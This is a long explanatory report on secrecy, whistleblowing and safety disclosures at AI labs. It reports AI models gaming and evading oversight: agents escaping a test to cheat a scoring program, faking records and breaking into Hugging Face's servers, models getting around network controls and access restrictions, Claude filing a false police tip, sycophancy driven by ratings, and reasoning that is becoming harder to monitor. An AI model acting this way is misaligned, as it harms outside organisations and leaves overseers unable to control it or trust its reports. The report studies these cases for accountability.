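In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI was asking departing employees to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a contract in which they promised never to criticise the company. People who signed it couldn't reveal that it existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and broke the promise, could lose all their vested equity. This was the part of their pay, earned over several years, that entitled them to a share of OpenAI's future profits. People normally keep vested equity when they leave a company, and for some OpenAI employees it was worth millions of dollars.

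Many companies offer departing employees extra money in return for a promise not to criticize the company, and those who decline keep everything they have already earned. OpenAI instead threatened to take back pay that departing employees had already earned if they refused to make that promise.

Vox later published some of the documents. They allowed OpenAI to cancel the units of anyone who didn't sign a release within 60 days of leaving. The company could also exclude former employees from the occasional sales it organised, which were almost the only way to turn the units into cash. Some people had seven days to decide whether to sign.

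Ordinary confidentiality agreements already protected OpenAI's secrets. The non-disparagement clause in its exit agreements also covered opinions, accurate statements and comments on public information. For example, a former safety researcher could have lost their vested equity for telling a journalist that one of OpenAI's published safety tests was weak.

The ban on mentioning the agreement made former employees' silence misleading. Unless outsiders know that former employees have promised not to criticise a company, they may assume that those people left with nothing to complain about.

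Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on forecasting and governance, left in April 2024 and refused to sign the exit agreement. He said he expected to lose equity that made up about 85% of his family's wealth. That August he told Fortune (2024) that there was a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research on the risks of artificial general intelligence, and that OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff had growing influence over what was appropriate to publish. OpenAI didn't respond to the magazine's request for comment. Cunningham made a similar complaint about economic research a year later. The two men worked on different subjects, which makes a general problem somewhat more likely, but neither named a paper that OpenAI had blocked.

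Sam Altman said the day after Piper's first report that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He called the provision embarrassing and said he hadn't known about it. Vox then published company documents from 2023 that granted similar powers and carried his signature. He may have been telling the truth, since chief executives sign many documents they haven't read closely. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, said that staff had noticed the problem about a month earlier.

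Within a week, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their units, whether or not they had signed. It also released them from their promise not to criticise the company, unless the promise was mutual. Nobody seems to have shown that OpenAI ever took back equity. But the threat could work without being carried out, because people who signed and kept quiet gave OpenAI no reason to act on it.

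In July 2024, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that some of the company's severance agreements had included non-disparagement terms. He said Anthropic was removing them and that anyone who had signed such an agreement was free to say so and to raise safety concerns.

### The arguments over secrecy in mid-2024

In June 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They wrote that AI companies "have strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight" (Axios, *OpenAI insiders' call*, 2024) and that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns. They asked companies to stop enforcing non-disparagement agreements over risk-related criticism and not to retaliate against staff who went public after other routes had failed.

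As Platformer pointed out, the signers gave few details of the risks that worried them. This made their warning hard to assess, since readers couldn't tell whether the signers had seen something alarming or disagreed with their employers about the future. But people who say a contract bars them from giving details can't be expected to publish them. The signers could have shared the details privately with a regulator, if there had been one with the authority and expertise to judge them.

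The Washington Post reported in July that some OpenAI insiders had complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets. They alleged that OpenAI's agreements required staff to get the company's consent before giving information to federal authorities, and to waive their right to whistleblower rewards. OpenAI said that its whistleblower policy protected employees' legal rights and that it had already removed the non-disparagement terms. In August a US senator asked Altman for records of changes to the agreements and of employees' requests to disclose information, according to a summary on Longterm Wiki.

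The complaint raised a more serious problem than the ban on criticism, because a former employee who can't talk to a journalist can still take a finding to the government unless a contract discourages that too. Even an unenforceable term may discourage someone who hasn't paid a lawyer to read it.

### Aschenbrenner's security memo

In April 2024, a month before the exit papers became public, The Information reported that OpenAI had fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov for allegedly leaking information. According to Silicon UK, the dismissals followed an internal investigation, and it wasn't clear what the two were supposed to have leaked. Aschenbrenner worked on the Superalignment team, which studied how people could control AI systems more capable than themselves. The Decoder, in *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*, described him as an ally of Ilya Sutskever,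 the chief scientist who had taken part in the attempt to remove Altman. Izmailov worked on reasoning in AI and doesn't appear to have given his side publicly.

Aschenbrenner gave his account, which involves two documents, in a podcast interview that June. In *OpenAI #8*, the blogger thezvi introduced it as the full story, "at least according to Leopold".

The first was Aschenbrenner's memo arguing that OpenAI's security was far too weak to stop foreign spies from stealing its models and methods. He showed it to colleagues and some senior managers, and after a serious security incident he also sent it to about two board members. He says that human resources then formally warned him for sending it to the board, and that when OpenAI later dismissed him, he heard that the memo was a major reason.

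The second document was about how to prepare for artificial general intelligence (AGI). Aschenbrenner had sent it to three outside researchers for comments, after removing what he considered sensitive. He says this was normal practice, and that the alleged leak was a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028.

OpenAI told the New York Times in July 2024 that it appreciated his concerns and that they "did not lead to his separation". It disagreed with his description of its security, and said it had dealt with the incident and told the board about it before he joined.

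Both accounts say he raised security concerns, but they differ on whether those concerns contributed to his dismissal. If managers did warn him over the memo, they punished him for informing the people responsible for supervising them, which is hard to call a leak. Sending the second document outside the company is a more ordinary offence. Whether OpenAI was right to fire him for it depends on how the company would treat other employees who did the same, and it has published nothing that would settle this.

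### Jones and the image generator

In December 2023, Shane Jones, an engineering manager at Microsoft, found a way around the safeguards of DALL-E 3, OpenAI's image generator, which Microsoft used in its own products. He reported it to Microsoft, which told him to report it to OpenAI. He did, and then posted an open letter on LinkedIn urging OpenAI's board to withdraw the generator until the company had fixed the problem.

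Jones says his manager told him that Microsoft's legal department wanted the letter taken down at once and would explain why later. He deleted it but says no explanation came. In January 2024, after fake sexual images of the singer Taylor Swift spread online, he described these events in another letter, to members of Congress and Washington State's attorney general. OpenAI replied that his technique did not get past its safety systems. Microsoft said it had investigated his report and had good internal channels for such concerns.

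In March Jones wrote to the Federal Trade Commission and Microsoft's board. His tests of Microsoft's image tool had produced violent and sexualised pictures, some from prompts that didn't ask for them. He wanted the company to withdraw the tool, or at least stop rating its app as suitable for everyone. CNBC reproduced some of his results. Within days Microsoft blocked several of the prompts he had used.

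Microsoft may have had a good reason to object to the LinkedIn letter, since a public description of an unfixed flaw can help people exploit it. Its lawyers could have met that concern by asking Jones to remove technical details. Instead, they had the whole letter taken down, including the request for better safeguards, which would not have helped anyone make a harmful image. Jones was still working at Microsoft when he wrote to the regulator, so the company had not fired him for speaking publicly. His case suggests that an employee can sometimes get a partial fix by going over the lawyers' heads, though the timing is the only public evidence that his March letter caused it.

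### The dismissals of October 2026

On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. A week later they published a four-page letter to three groups that oversee or advise on safety at the company. In it, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, described their jobs:

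- Korbak, who had worked at Anthropic, studied chain-of-thought monitorability, which is how well people can detect misbehaviour by reading the reasoning that a model writes out. He helped find out why this had become harder with OpenAI's Astra models.
- Wang had led a team at the UK AI Security Institute. At OpenAI she co-led work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough. She also coined the term "pacing", later used in the name of a petition that 394 OpenAI employees signed.
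- Balesni was a founding member of Apollo Research, a safety evaluator. At OpenAI he tested models for misalignment, meaning behaviour that conflicts with what their developers intend, and worked with other companies on commitments to keep models monitorable.

All three dealt with results that could delay OpenAI or cost it money. Korbak and Balesni had also helped investigate the July Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into another company's servers. OpenAI had asked the evaluator METR to investigate independently, and Korbak was its technical contact.

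Korbak said on X that OpenAI told him he was losing his job because of how he had communicated with METR. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that he was told this in a meeting, not in writing, and that a security guard then walked him out of the building. "Talking to METR was my job," Korbak wrote. In their letter, the three say that the investigation had no precedent, that OpenAI was still developing its policies during the work, and that Korbak tried to follow those policies as they stood at the time.

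OpenAI gave Wang a different reason, that she had opened an executive's email. She says she had permission to use the account for recruiting, and that when she no longer needed it, she asked the IT department to remove her access, but it didn't. She says the executive's messages appeared in her own inbox without any clear label, and that she opened a sensitive one by accident and told the executive within minutes. This should be easy to check, because her request to the IT department and her message to the executive would both have timestamps.

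Balesni also talked to outsiders as part of his work with other companies. According to the letter, he discussed this work with board members and senior executives, kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. He wrote on X that he believed the three had lost their jobs "for prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation".

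The researchers also denied being the source of a September article in The Information about a technique in Astra that could make models harder to monitor. They said they didn't know who the source was, and that the article had harmed their efforts to get companies to agree on limits. That is a plausible reason for them not to have leaked it, though the account of the harm is their own. They also mentioned a rumour about a shared board-level memo, and said OpenAI had never raised it with them.

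### OpenAI's account

OpenAI first said that the three researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". On 9 October, the day after their letter, it wrote that "a thorough investigation found they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). It called their conduct a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It added that its work required a high degree of trust.

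The company told Forlini it had found a pattern of misconduct, including several violations. It did not connect the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident, although Korbak says he heard such a connection made in the meeting.

| Point | The researchers | OpenAI | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| The three lost their jobs | Yes | Yes, after an investigation | Agreed |
| Korbak dealt with METR | Yes, as part of his job | Chose METR to investigate | Agreed |
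| Reason for Korbak's dismissal | The way he communicated with METR | Violations of information policy | Disputed |
| State of the rules | Still under development during the investigation | Clear | Disputed |
| Safety concerns played a part | Balesni believes so | No | Disputed |
| Wang opened an executive's email | Yes, by accident | No public details | Known from Wang |
| Information mishandled, and who received it | Deny giving confidential information to outsiders | No public details | Undisclosed |

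Both sides could be right about the rules. OpenAI may have had a clear general policy on confidential information while its staff were still working out what METR could see. If so, Korbak could have broken that policy by doing what he thought the investigation required. OpenAI could clear up much of this by publishing the policies that applied in August, with their dates, without revealing the confidential information itself.

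METR published its report in late August, about a month before the dismissals, so firing Korbak couldn't have stopped it. Nobody has identified a finding that OpenAI kept from the public by dismissing these three people. If the dismissals do suppress information, it will probably be because their former colleagues choose to tell future investigators less.

### Signal messages and questions from Congress

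Later in October, reporters heard that OpenAI had checked the researchers' personal phones during the investigation, according to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI had reportedly found disappearing messages turned on in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit. The chats were on Signal, an encrypted messaging app that can delete messages automatically after a set time.

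The use of disappearing messages makes OpenAI's account more plausible but doesn't confirm it, because people use them for privacy as well as to leak secrets. The setting also deletes evidence that could show whether someone leaked. An employer could reasonably forbid staff to discuss work this way, because it can't later check what they shared. It is not public whether OpenAI had such a rule.

The reports also raise the question of what would justify a conversation with someone at Redwood Research. Korbak plainly had to give METR some information, because OpenAI had chosen it as its investigator, but that reason doesn't apply to Redwood. The researchers' letter doesn't address the question or mention Greenblatt or Signal. Its broader argument may provide a justification, since the three wrote that OpenAI had encouraged staff to draw on independent safety organisations.

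On 29 October, twenty Democratic members of the House of Representatives, led by Greg Casar of Texas, wrote to Altman. They asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why this justified firing them, and whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups. They requested answers by 13 November and a promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information.

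The lawmakers called the three researchers "apparent whistleblowers", which assumes the answer to one of the questions they asked. The researchers mostly say they were doing their jobs, not exposing wrongdoing. The difference could matter legally, because an employee who shares a document to get expert advice may not have reported anything that a whistleblower law covers.

The lawmakers also cited a New York Times report that two OpenAI employees had warned executives months before the Hugging Face incident that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives reportedly replied that testing had to move quickly for the models to ship on time. If the report is accurate, those employees felt able to speak up before the dismissals, and the incident confirmed their concerns.

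### How a dismissal silences other people

The researchers wrote that their former colleagues had become afraid to speak. "If conduct that was considered normal last month now constitutes grounds for sudden dismissal," they argued, everyone at OpenAI has to guess what is allowed. Wang said the message to remaining staff was "you could be next, without being told why". The researchers have an interest in saying this, and no public survey of OpenAI's staff confirms that they are afraid, but the reasoning holds even if OpenAI was right to fire the researchers.

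To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a researcher thinks there is a 10% chance that their lab's managers punish ordinary contact with outside evaluators. Then three colleagues who had such contact lose their jobs, and the lab gives only a vague reason. If this is five times as likely at a lab that punishes ordinary contact as at one that doesn't, the odds rise from 1:9 to 5:9, so the researcher should now put the chance at about 36%.

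The researcher would reach the same 36% even if all three had leaked secrets, because nothing the company said would let anyone at the lab tell whether they had. If managers had shown staff convincing evidence of a serious leak, the dismissals would have been about as likely at either kind of lab, and the estimate would have stayed near 10%. Without an explanation, staff have little to go on except rumours, and the three researchers wrote that the number of rumours worried them.

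Unclear rules also deter conscientious researchers more than people who plan to sell secrets, who know that this is forbidden and would gain little from a clearer policy. A researcher who wants to follow the rules is more likely to cancel a call with an evaluator or to send only what a lawyer has approved. The evaluator then gets the company's official answers but fewer of the early doubts that people mention in conversation, such as a suspicion that a test isn't measuring what it should.

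The researchers asked OpenAI to do three things:

- keep its September promise to embed outside safety auditors in the company, without using the dismissals as a reason to withdraw
- avoid developments that would make its most capable models harder to monitor
- publicly support open discussion between its safety staff and outsiders, and set out clearly how employees may work with them

OpenAI has since signed agreements with METR and other outside assessors, so it did not use the dismissals to end that work. Granting the third request would do the most to reduce the fear of accidentally breaking a rule, and would take little effort, but it wouldn't help staff who think the company will find a pretext whatever the rules say.

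### Why labs need some enforceable secrecy

A strong general argument supports OpenAI's position. A leading lab holds information that could do serious damage, such as the files needed to run its models, unfixed security flaws, and tests showing how a model could help make a weapon. If employees could share whatever they thought the world should know, one person's bad judgement would be enough to expose it. Suppose 1,000 people know a dangerous secret and each has a 0.1% chance in a given year of wrongly deciding to share it. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one does so that year is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%.

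A lab therefore can't rely on good intentions, and a rule it never enforces won't protect much. Aschenbrenner's memo supports this argument, since he thought OpenAI guarded its secrets too loosely. The three researchers don't reject it either. They defend Balesni partly by saying that he removed sensitive details before sharing anything.

Labs also have reasons not to explain a dismissal in public. A full explanation might repeat the secret, expose a colleague who gave evidence or lead to a lawsuit from the person dismissed. A company might therefore put out statements as vague as OpenAI's whether its case was good or weak.

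The argument for secrecy does not support OpenAI's old exit agreements, because a promise not to criticise a company protects its reputation, and the confidentiality agreement already covered the dangerous information. It supports Microsoft's lawyers only to the extent that Jones's letter would have helped someone misuse the image generator.

A lab can also protect its secrets while telling dismissed employees what violations it found. OpenAI could give each of the three a written list, under the confidentiality terms they already accepted. Its Safety and Security Committee, one of the groups they wrote to, could then compare that list with the policies, the IT records and what other employees had routinely shared with METR. This wouldn't put any secret at further risk, since the confidentiality rules don't stop OpenAI from sharing information with its own committee. The committee would still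 be judging its own company's decision, so staff might reasonably want an outsider to see the same evidence.

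## Findings that changed what a lab did, 2025–2026

Although OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026, in the months before that it had published many unfavorable findings about its own models and paused some of its most valuable work because of them. Anthropic did much the same. Some of these findings led to changes within days, while others went unnoticed for months or had little effect until something went wrong in public.

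### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, or overly agreeable. It flattered users, reinforced their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive plans.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how its model came to flatter users. During one stage of training, a program scores the model's answers, and the model becomes more likely to give answers like the high-scoring ones. OpenAI had added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. The company thinks the added score and other changes weakened the influence of the main score, which had been limiting flattery.

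Before release, OpenAI ran automated tests and gave the update to a small number of users. The test results were generally good, and the users seemed to like the model. Experienced employees also chatted with it, which the company calls "vibe checks". Some said that it "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style, and none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance on chatbots, but its launch process did not include a sycophancy test.

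Managers had to weigh good numbers against a vague unease, and they chose to rely on the numbers. The programmer and blogger Willison (2025) called this the biggest mistake in the affair. That judgment is easier to make in hindsight. People who chat with every new model probably often find something odd, and a company that halted a release each time they did would release very little.

But the user trial was a poor way to check for this fault, because sycophancy can raise the ratings that the trial measured. In a hypothetical trial of 1,000 people, the update gets 50 more thumbs-up than the previous version, but it encourages five people to stop taking a medicine they need. The ratings still improve, and those five people may have pressed thumbs-up themselves.

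By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see from early use that the model wasn't behaving as intended. Staff changed its standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's short first explanation, said the company had fallen short. A longer explanation on 2 May disclosed the testers' doubts. OpenAI volunteered this information, which nobody could have learned by using ChatGPT, even though it made the company's decision look worse.

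OpenAI also changed its launch rules, saying it would block a launch over problems with deception, reliability or personality, even if user trials looked good and the only evidence was testers' impressions. It promised to test for sycophancy and to describe the known limitations of all updates, including small ones. A tester with the same concern could now cite a written rule, but OpenAI didn't say how many testers must object or who settles a disagreement, so a manager could still overrule them.

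### METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, the company let outsiders examine what had happened. Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who was working for METR as a contractor, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. (Greenblatt's role gives Tomek Korbak, METR's contact at OpenAI, a possible work reason for their Signal chats, depending on what they discussed and when.)

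METR published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* on 26 August 2026. About 1,200 agents that should have had no contact with one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. The main aim seems to have been to learn how the test's scoring program worked in order to cheat it. About 7% of the agents' records contained faked entries, all of them small trials as far as METR could tell.

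This was embarrassing for OpenAI, and METR published it within seven weeks of the attack. The terms still gave OpenAI a lot of control. It set the dates that METR could examine, and the two sides agreed on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had added. The agreement left out:

- how the behaviour arose in training
- whether it was part of a wider pattern
- how well OpenAI's safeguards worked
- whether its planned fixes would be enough
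- the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems

METR itself had just argued for broader inquiries. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wanted investigators to trace such behaviour to its causes in training and judge the developer's remedies. METR accepted that this could take weeks or months and that a narrower investigation could give the public basic facts sooner. The investigation it then carried out was of this narrower kind.

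OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report. METR had the right to describe the terms in general and to warn readers about important gaps. METR wrote that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions. One of the gaps METR noted concerns how OpenAI trained and used the main model involved.

In a footnote, METR admitted that concern for its working relationships with companies affected some of its drafting and redaction choices. It worried that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future. METR stands by its conclusions. Few investigators would disclose this, and the disclosure makes the report more trustworthy on the facts, but the tone is probably milder than it would otherwise have been.

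A commenter on the LessWrong forum version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* blamed OpenAI for demanding restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted investigators to have access like that of the NTSB, the American agency that investigates transport accidents.

OpenAI gave METR more access than it had first agreed to, which was two days on site with about 285 records that OpenAI had selected. When METR pointed out what was missing, OpenAI invited the team back and increased the total to about 1,300 records. These were too long for three people to read, so METR relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to read them. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on the same model. METR found that Sol tended to describe the agents' conduct too charitably, and couldn't rule out that Sol had misled the team.

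Signs of trouble appeared before the attack. Researchers told METR that the models had been setting up unauthorised message boards since at least May. On 5 July OpenAI began treating the failure of an internal software service as a security incident, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Two days later it began launching the tests in which agents used that service to communicate. Staff may not yet have known that models had caused the failure. If they did, OpenAI went ahead with the tests despite an unwelcome finding.

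### Two pauses in training

Right after the incident, OpenAI stopped its most advanced models from running in its research systems if they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It resumed some of this work fairly quickly under tighter controls. On 18 August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned training run remained on hold.

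OpenAI gave a second reason for slowing down. On 7 August it had decided that its upcoming model Astra might have reached "Critical", the top level for hacking ability in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's rules for severe risks. The decision triggered closer monitoring whenever Astra used tools.

OpenAI said these measures came with "great cost and delays to frontier research" and estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. However, Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller training runs and work on products continued. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) notes that the labs preferred the milder word "pacing" and that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping.

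OpenAI had launched Astra by 11 September, less than four weeks after the announcement. The August pause therefore delayed OpenAI's work but did not keep a model with possibly critical abilities off the market for long. OpenAI may have made Astra safe enough in that time, but we can't tell from the length of the pause. In the week of 11 September, Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that Sam Altman had talked to staff about a voluntary pause with competing labs.

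The second pause began on 20 September, after a research model found a gap in OpenAI's network controls and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring software caught this within 15 minutes, and a person began checking three minutes later. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October while it looked for the cause and added two more barriers.

Stopping the job itself took about two and a half hours. Under rules OpenAI had published in August, staff were expected to pause an activity if they couldn't dismiss a top-priority alert within 30 minutes. If this alert had top priority, they missed that target by a wide margin. OpenAI has since built a central system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, but this won't fix the problem if staff spent most of the two and a half hours deciding whether to give the order.

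### New reviews and less readable reasoning

On 18 November OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out rules for three stages: research, use by employees and public release. According to 日本時事新聞, a model can move to the next stage only after a safety review of the model and its safeguards. If the evidence falls short, OpenAI may stop training or postpone the release. An internal Safety Advisory Group may check these decisions, and a board committee oversees them.

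Two months earlier, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* had introduced a process for disclosing misbehaviour by the company's models, along with six reports on cases from the previous six months. Any employee can propose that OpenAI disclose an incident, and the Safety Advisory Group decides if people disagree. A researcher can therefore get a finding considered against a manager's wishes, but the company still makes the final decision.

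OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes that labs should have to produce structured, written safety arguments before continuing any advanced reinforcement-learning run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", so this is a goal and not yet a binding limit.

Much of OpenAI's monitoring depends on reading the reasoning that models write out. In November 2026, OpenAI published research suggesting that this will get harder. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that models' ability to reason without writing out their reasoning closely follows improvements in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. Every lab wants better pretraining because it makes models more useful, but it may also make them harder to monitor. The UK AI Security Institute reported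 in December that newer models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and can better control what their reasoning reveals when asked.

This was an unwelcome finding in the full sense, since it weakens a safeguard on which OpenAI relies. OpenAI still released it.

### Anthropic's reports on Claude

In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests for cases where its model Claude might have reached the internet. On 30 July it reported three incidents in which Claude had entered other organisations' systems. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation, but a mistake in an outside partner's test setup had connected it to the real internet.

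The search missed a fourth incident, from January. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff discovered it in August, in further records they found while preparing material for METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. METR's involvement therefore exposed the incident before METR had read anything, because staff had to assemble a complete set of files for an outsider.

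The UK AI Security Institute found another case in its own tests and published it on 4 August. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), published on 23 October, says that in 9 of the institute's 43 runs, Claude Mythos 5 went beyond its task in ways that affected real people and organisations. Readers could compare Anthropic's analysis with the government institute's earlier account.

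When OpenAI announced its August pause, Anthropic said its own safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might call for one, according to Axios. Less than two weeks later, Anthropic described a pause of its own. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic moved some teams to security work and let them return to their previous jobs only after they met set criteria. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic promised a deeper analysis of the incidents.

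On 9 October Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed less serious behaviour of four kinds:

- using a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- getting around a restriction to reach data behind a fee or an access code
- using link-shortening services to avoid limits on a tool that fetches web pages

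Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic told each agency, briefed the White House and suspended live internet access in its internal evaluations. It called the effects minimal. It didn't name the organisations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

Claude sent a false tip in July to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, according to an October 2026 report in Fortune. The site marked the tip as spam. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

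The police could judge better than Anthropic how much damage the tip did, but for two months they didn't know about it. Anthropic could fairly say the damage was small, since the tip went to a spam folder. It may also have been unaware of the tip for most of that time, in which case the problem was detection rather than candour. The delay would have been the same if Anthropic had deliberately withheld the news, so outsiders would need to know when someone there first read the record.

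### Complaints from inside OpenAI

David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had resigned by early October 2026. He called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary.

Robinson's opinion matters more than most because his job was to turn the company's safety findings into public documents. But it is a general judgement, and "broken" could refer to rushed deadlines, weak controls or managers who ignored bad news. OpenAI's reply doesn't contradict him, because a company can pause training twice after things go wrong and still have a culture that makes such trouble likely. He also left before OpenAI published its November rules, so his account can't show whether they work.

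In November Axios reported a rift between researchers and managers, and the companies responded. That makes it less likely that Robinson was just one unhappy employee, although people who talk to reporters about a rift are usually unhappy themselves.

Two employees reportedly warned executives about poor monitoring before the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI's August announcement supports part of their complaint. The company said it had focused monitoring on the activities it thought were riskiest and had not covered every training run or other use of models with tools. After the incident, OpenAI required monitoring for all training and evaluations with tools on models at least as capable as Sol.

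If the report is right, executives had the warning for months but extended the monitoring only after agents had broken into another company. The GPT-4o case was similar but smaller. In both cases, employees noticed a problem early, and OpenAI changed course once the consequences were public.

### Why these findings got through

The speed of each response depended a great deal on how the company found out.

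| Event | Company's response | When outsiders learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, 24–25 April 2025 | Began restoring the old version on 28 April | Immediately, by using it |
| Hugging Face attack, July 2026 | Restricted research models at once, later paused some training | July 2026 |
| OpenAI model reaches the internet, 20 September 2026 | Stopped the job in about 2.5 hours and paused training until 1 October | By 18 November |
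| Claude enters an outside system, January 2026 | Found the incident in August | 9 September |
| Claude sends a false police tip, July 2026 | Took about two months to detect and report it | By October 2026 |

Outside witnesses explain a lot of this. Millions of people could see what GPT-4o was doing. Hugging Face had its own records of the attack and cut off the agents' access, so OpenAI could not have kept the incident quiet. A government institute published one of the Claude cases before Anthropic analysed it. Witnesses don't explain everything, because nobody outside OpenAI seems to have noticed the breach in September. But by then several outside groups were asking about the company's models, and hiding a second escape would have been very risky.

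The effect of visible harm is hard to separate from the effect of having witnesses, since the people harmed are usually the ones who notice. The best available test is the September pause, when OpenAI stopped its most important training for eleven days even though no one reported any damage. It might not have done so before July, because people often take a near miss more seriously after a serious accident, at least for a while.

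Preset thresholds also seem to have helped. When OpenAI decided that Astra might be at the Critical level, it already had a category for the problem, so staff didn't have to persuade managers from scratch that the result was important. The people who tested GPT-4o had nothing like this. But OpenAI wrote its thresholds and can change them. It also announced the August pause after both the Astra result and the Hugging Face attack, so outsiders can't tell whether the threshold would have been enough without the attack.

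Pending regulation may have encouraged openness in 2026. OpenAI has a separate framework for models covered by the EU's AI Act, although it says its own practices sometimes go beyond what the law requires. It has also used the Hugging Face attack in its lobbying. *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* cites the attack as a reason for stronger safety and security standards across the industry. A company that expects new rules has good reason to be seen helping to write them. Regulation is a weaker explanation for OpenAI's openness about GPT-4o, since its account of that failure concerned its own launch process and asked nothing of governments.

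Candour can also improve a company's reputation. METR praised OpenAI for being forthcoming. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) covered the September reports together with the new internal process for raising safety issues, which is better publicity than a leak would have been. But a company that wanted only the praise could have published the reports without the pauses. Delaying research and spending a fifth more on computing are costly signals of the kind Helen Toner's paper described, so reputation is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

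The research on written reasoning is the hardest for most of these theories to explain. It involved no accident or victim, and no public threshold forced OpenAI to release it. It may have been easier to publish because the problem affects every lab. If all advanced models are becoming harder to monitor, customers have no reason to leave OpenAI for a competitor, and the finding supports the company's argument for common rules. None of these disclosures showed that a competitor's model was safer, the kind of result DeepMind's researchers said their lab held back.

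## What medicine and academic partnerships did about suppressed results

In 1996 Nancy Olivieri, a blood specialist at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto, concluded that deferiprone, a drug she was testing, had stopped working well in some patients. People who need regular blood transfusions build up excess iron, which can damage the heart and liver, and deferiprone removes it. Olivieri wanted to tell her patients, but Apotex, the company developing the drug, disagreed with her reading of the data. It ended the trials and threatened to sue her, citing a confidentiality clause in one of her contracts. She told the patients anyway, later reported signs of liver damage as well, and published her findings in 1998.

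Apotex had a scientific case, since other researchers disputed the liver damage and regulators in Europe and the United States later licensed the drug. But patients taking it had good reason to be told about a possible risk while the experts argued, and Apotex used the contract to try to keep that from them. In 2001 an inquiry set up by Canada's association of university teachers largely took Olivieri's side.

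In the same year, after several disputes of this kind, the editors of leading medical journals announced that they would not publish a study if its sponsor had sole control of the data or could withhold the results. Drug companies had to take this seriously because doctors use those journals to decide what to prescribe. Editors have less power over AI labs, which can post papers on their own websites.

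The editors' rule also did nothing about studies that nobody submitted. Counting those studies required a complete list of the studies that companies had run.

### What regulators saw and what journals printed

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has such a list for new drugs. A company that wants approval must give the agency the results of all its mid-stage and late-stage trials, including the failures. In 2008 Erick Turner and colleagues compared the FDA's files on 74 trials of 12 antidepressants with what doctors could read in journals. The table is based on the figures in *Reporting bias in medical research*.

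| FDA's view of the trial | Trials | Published as positive | Published as not positive | Unpublished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 11 | 3 | 22 |

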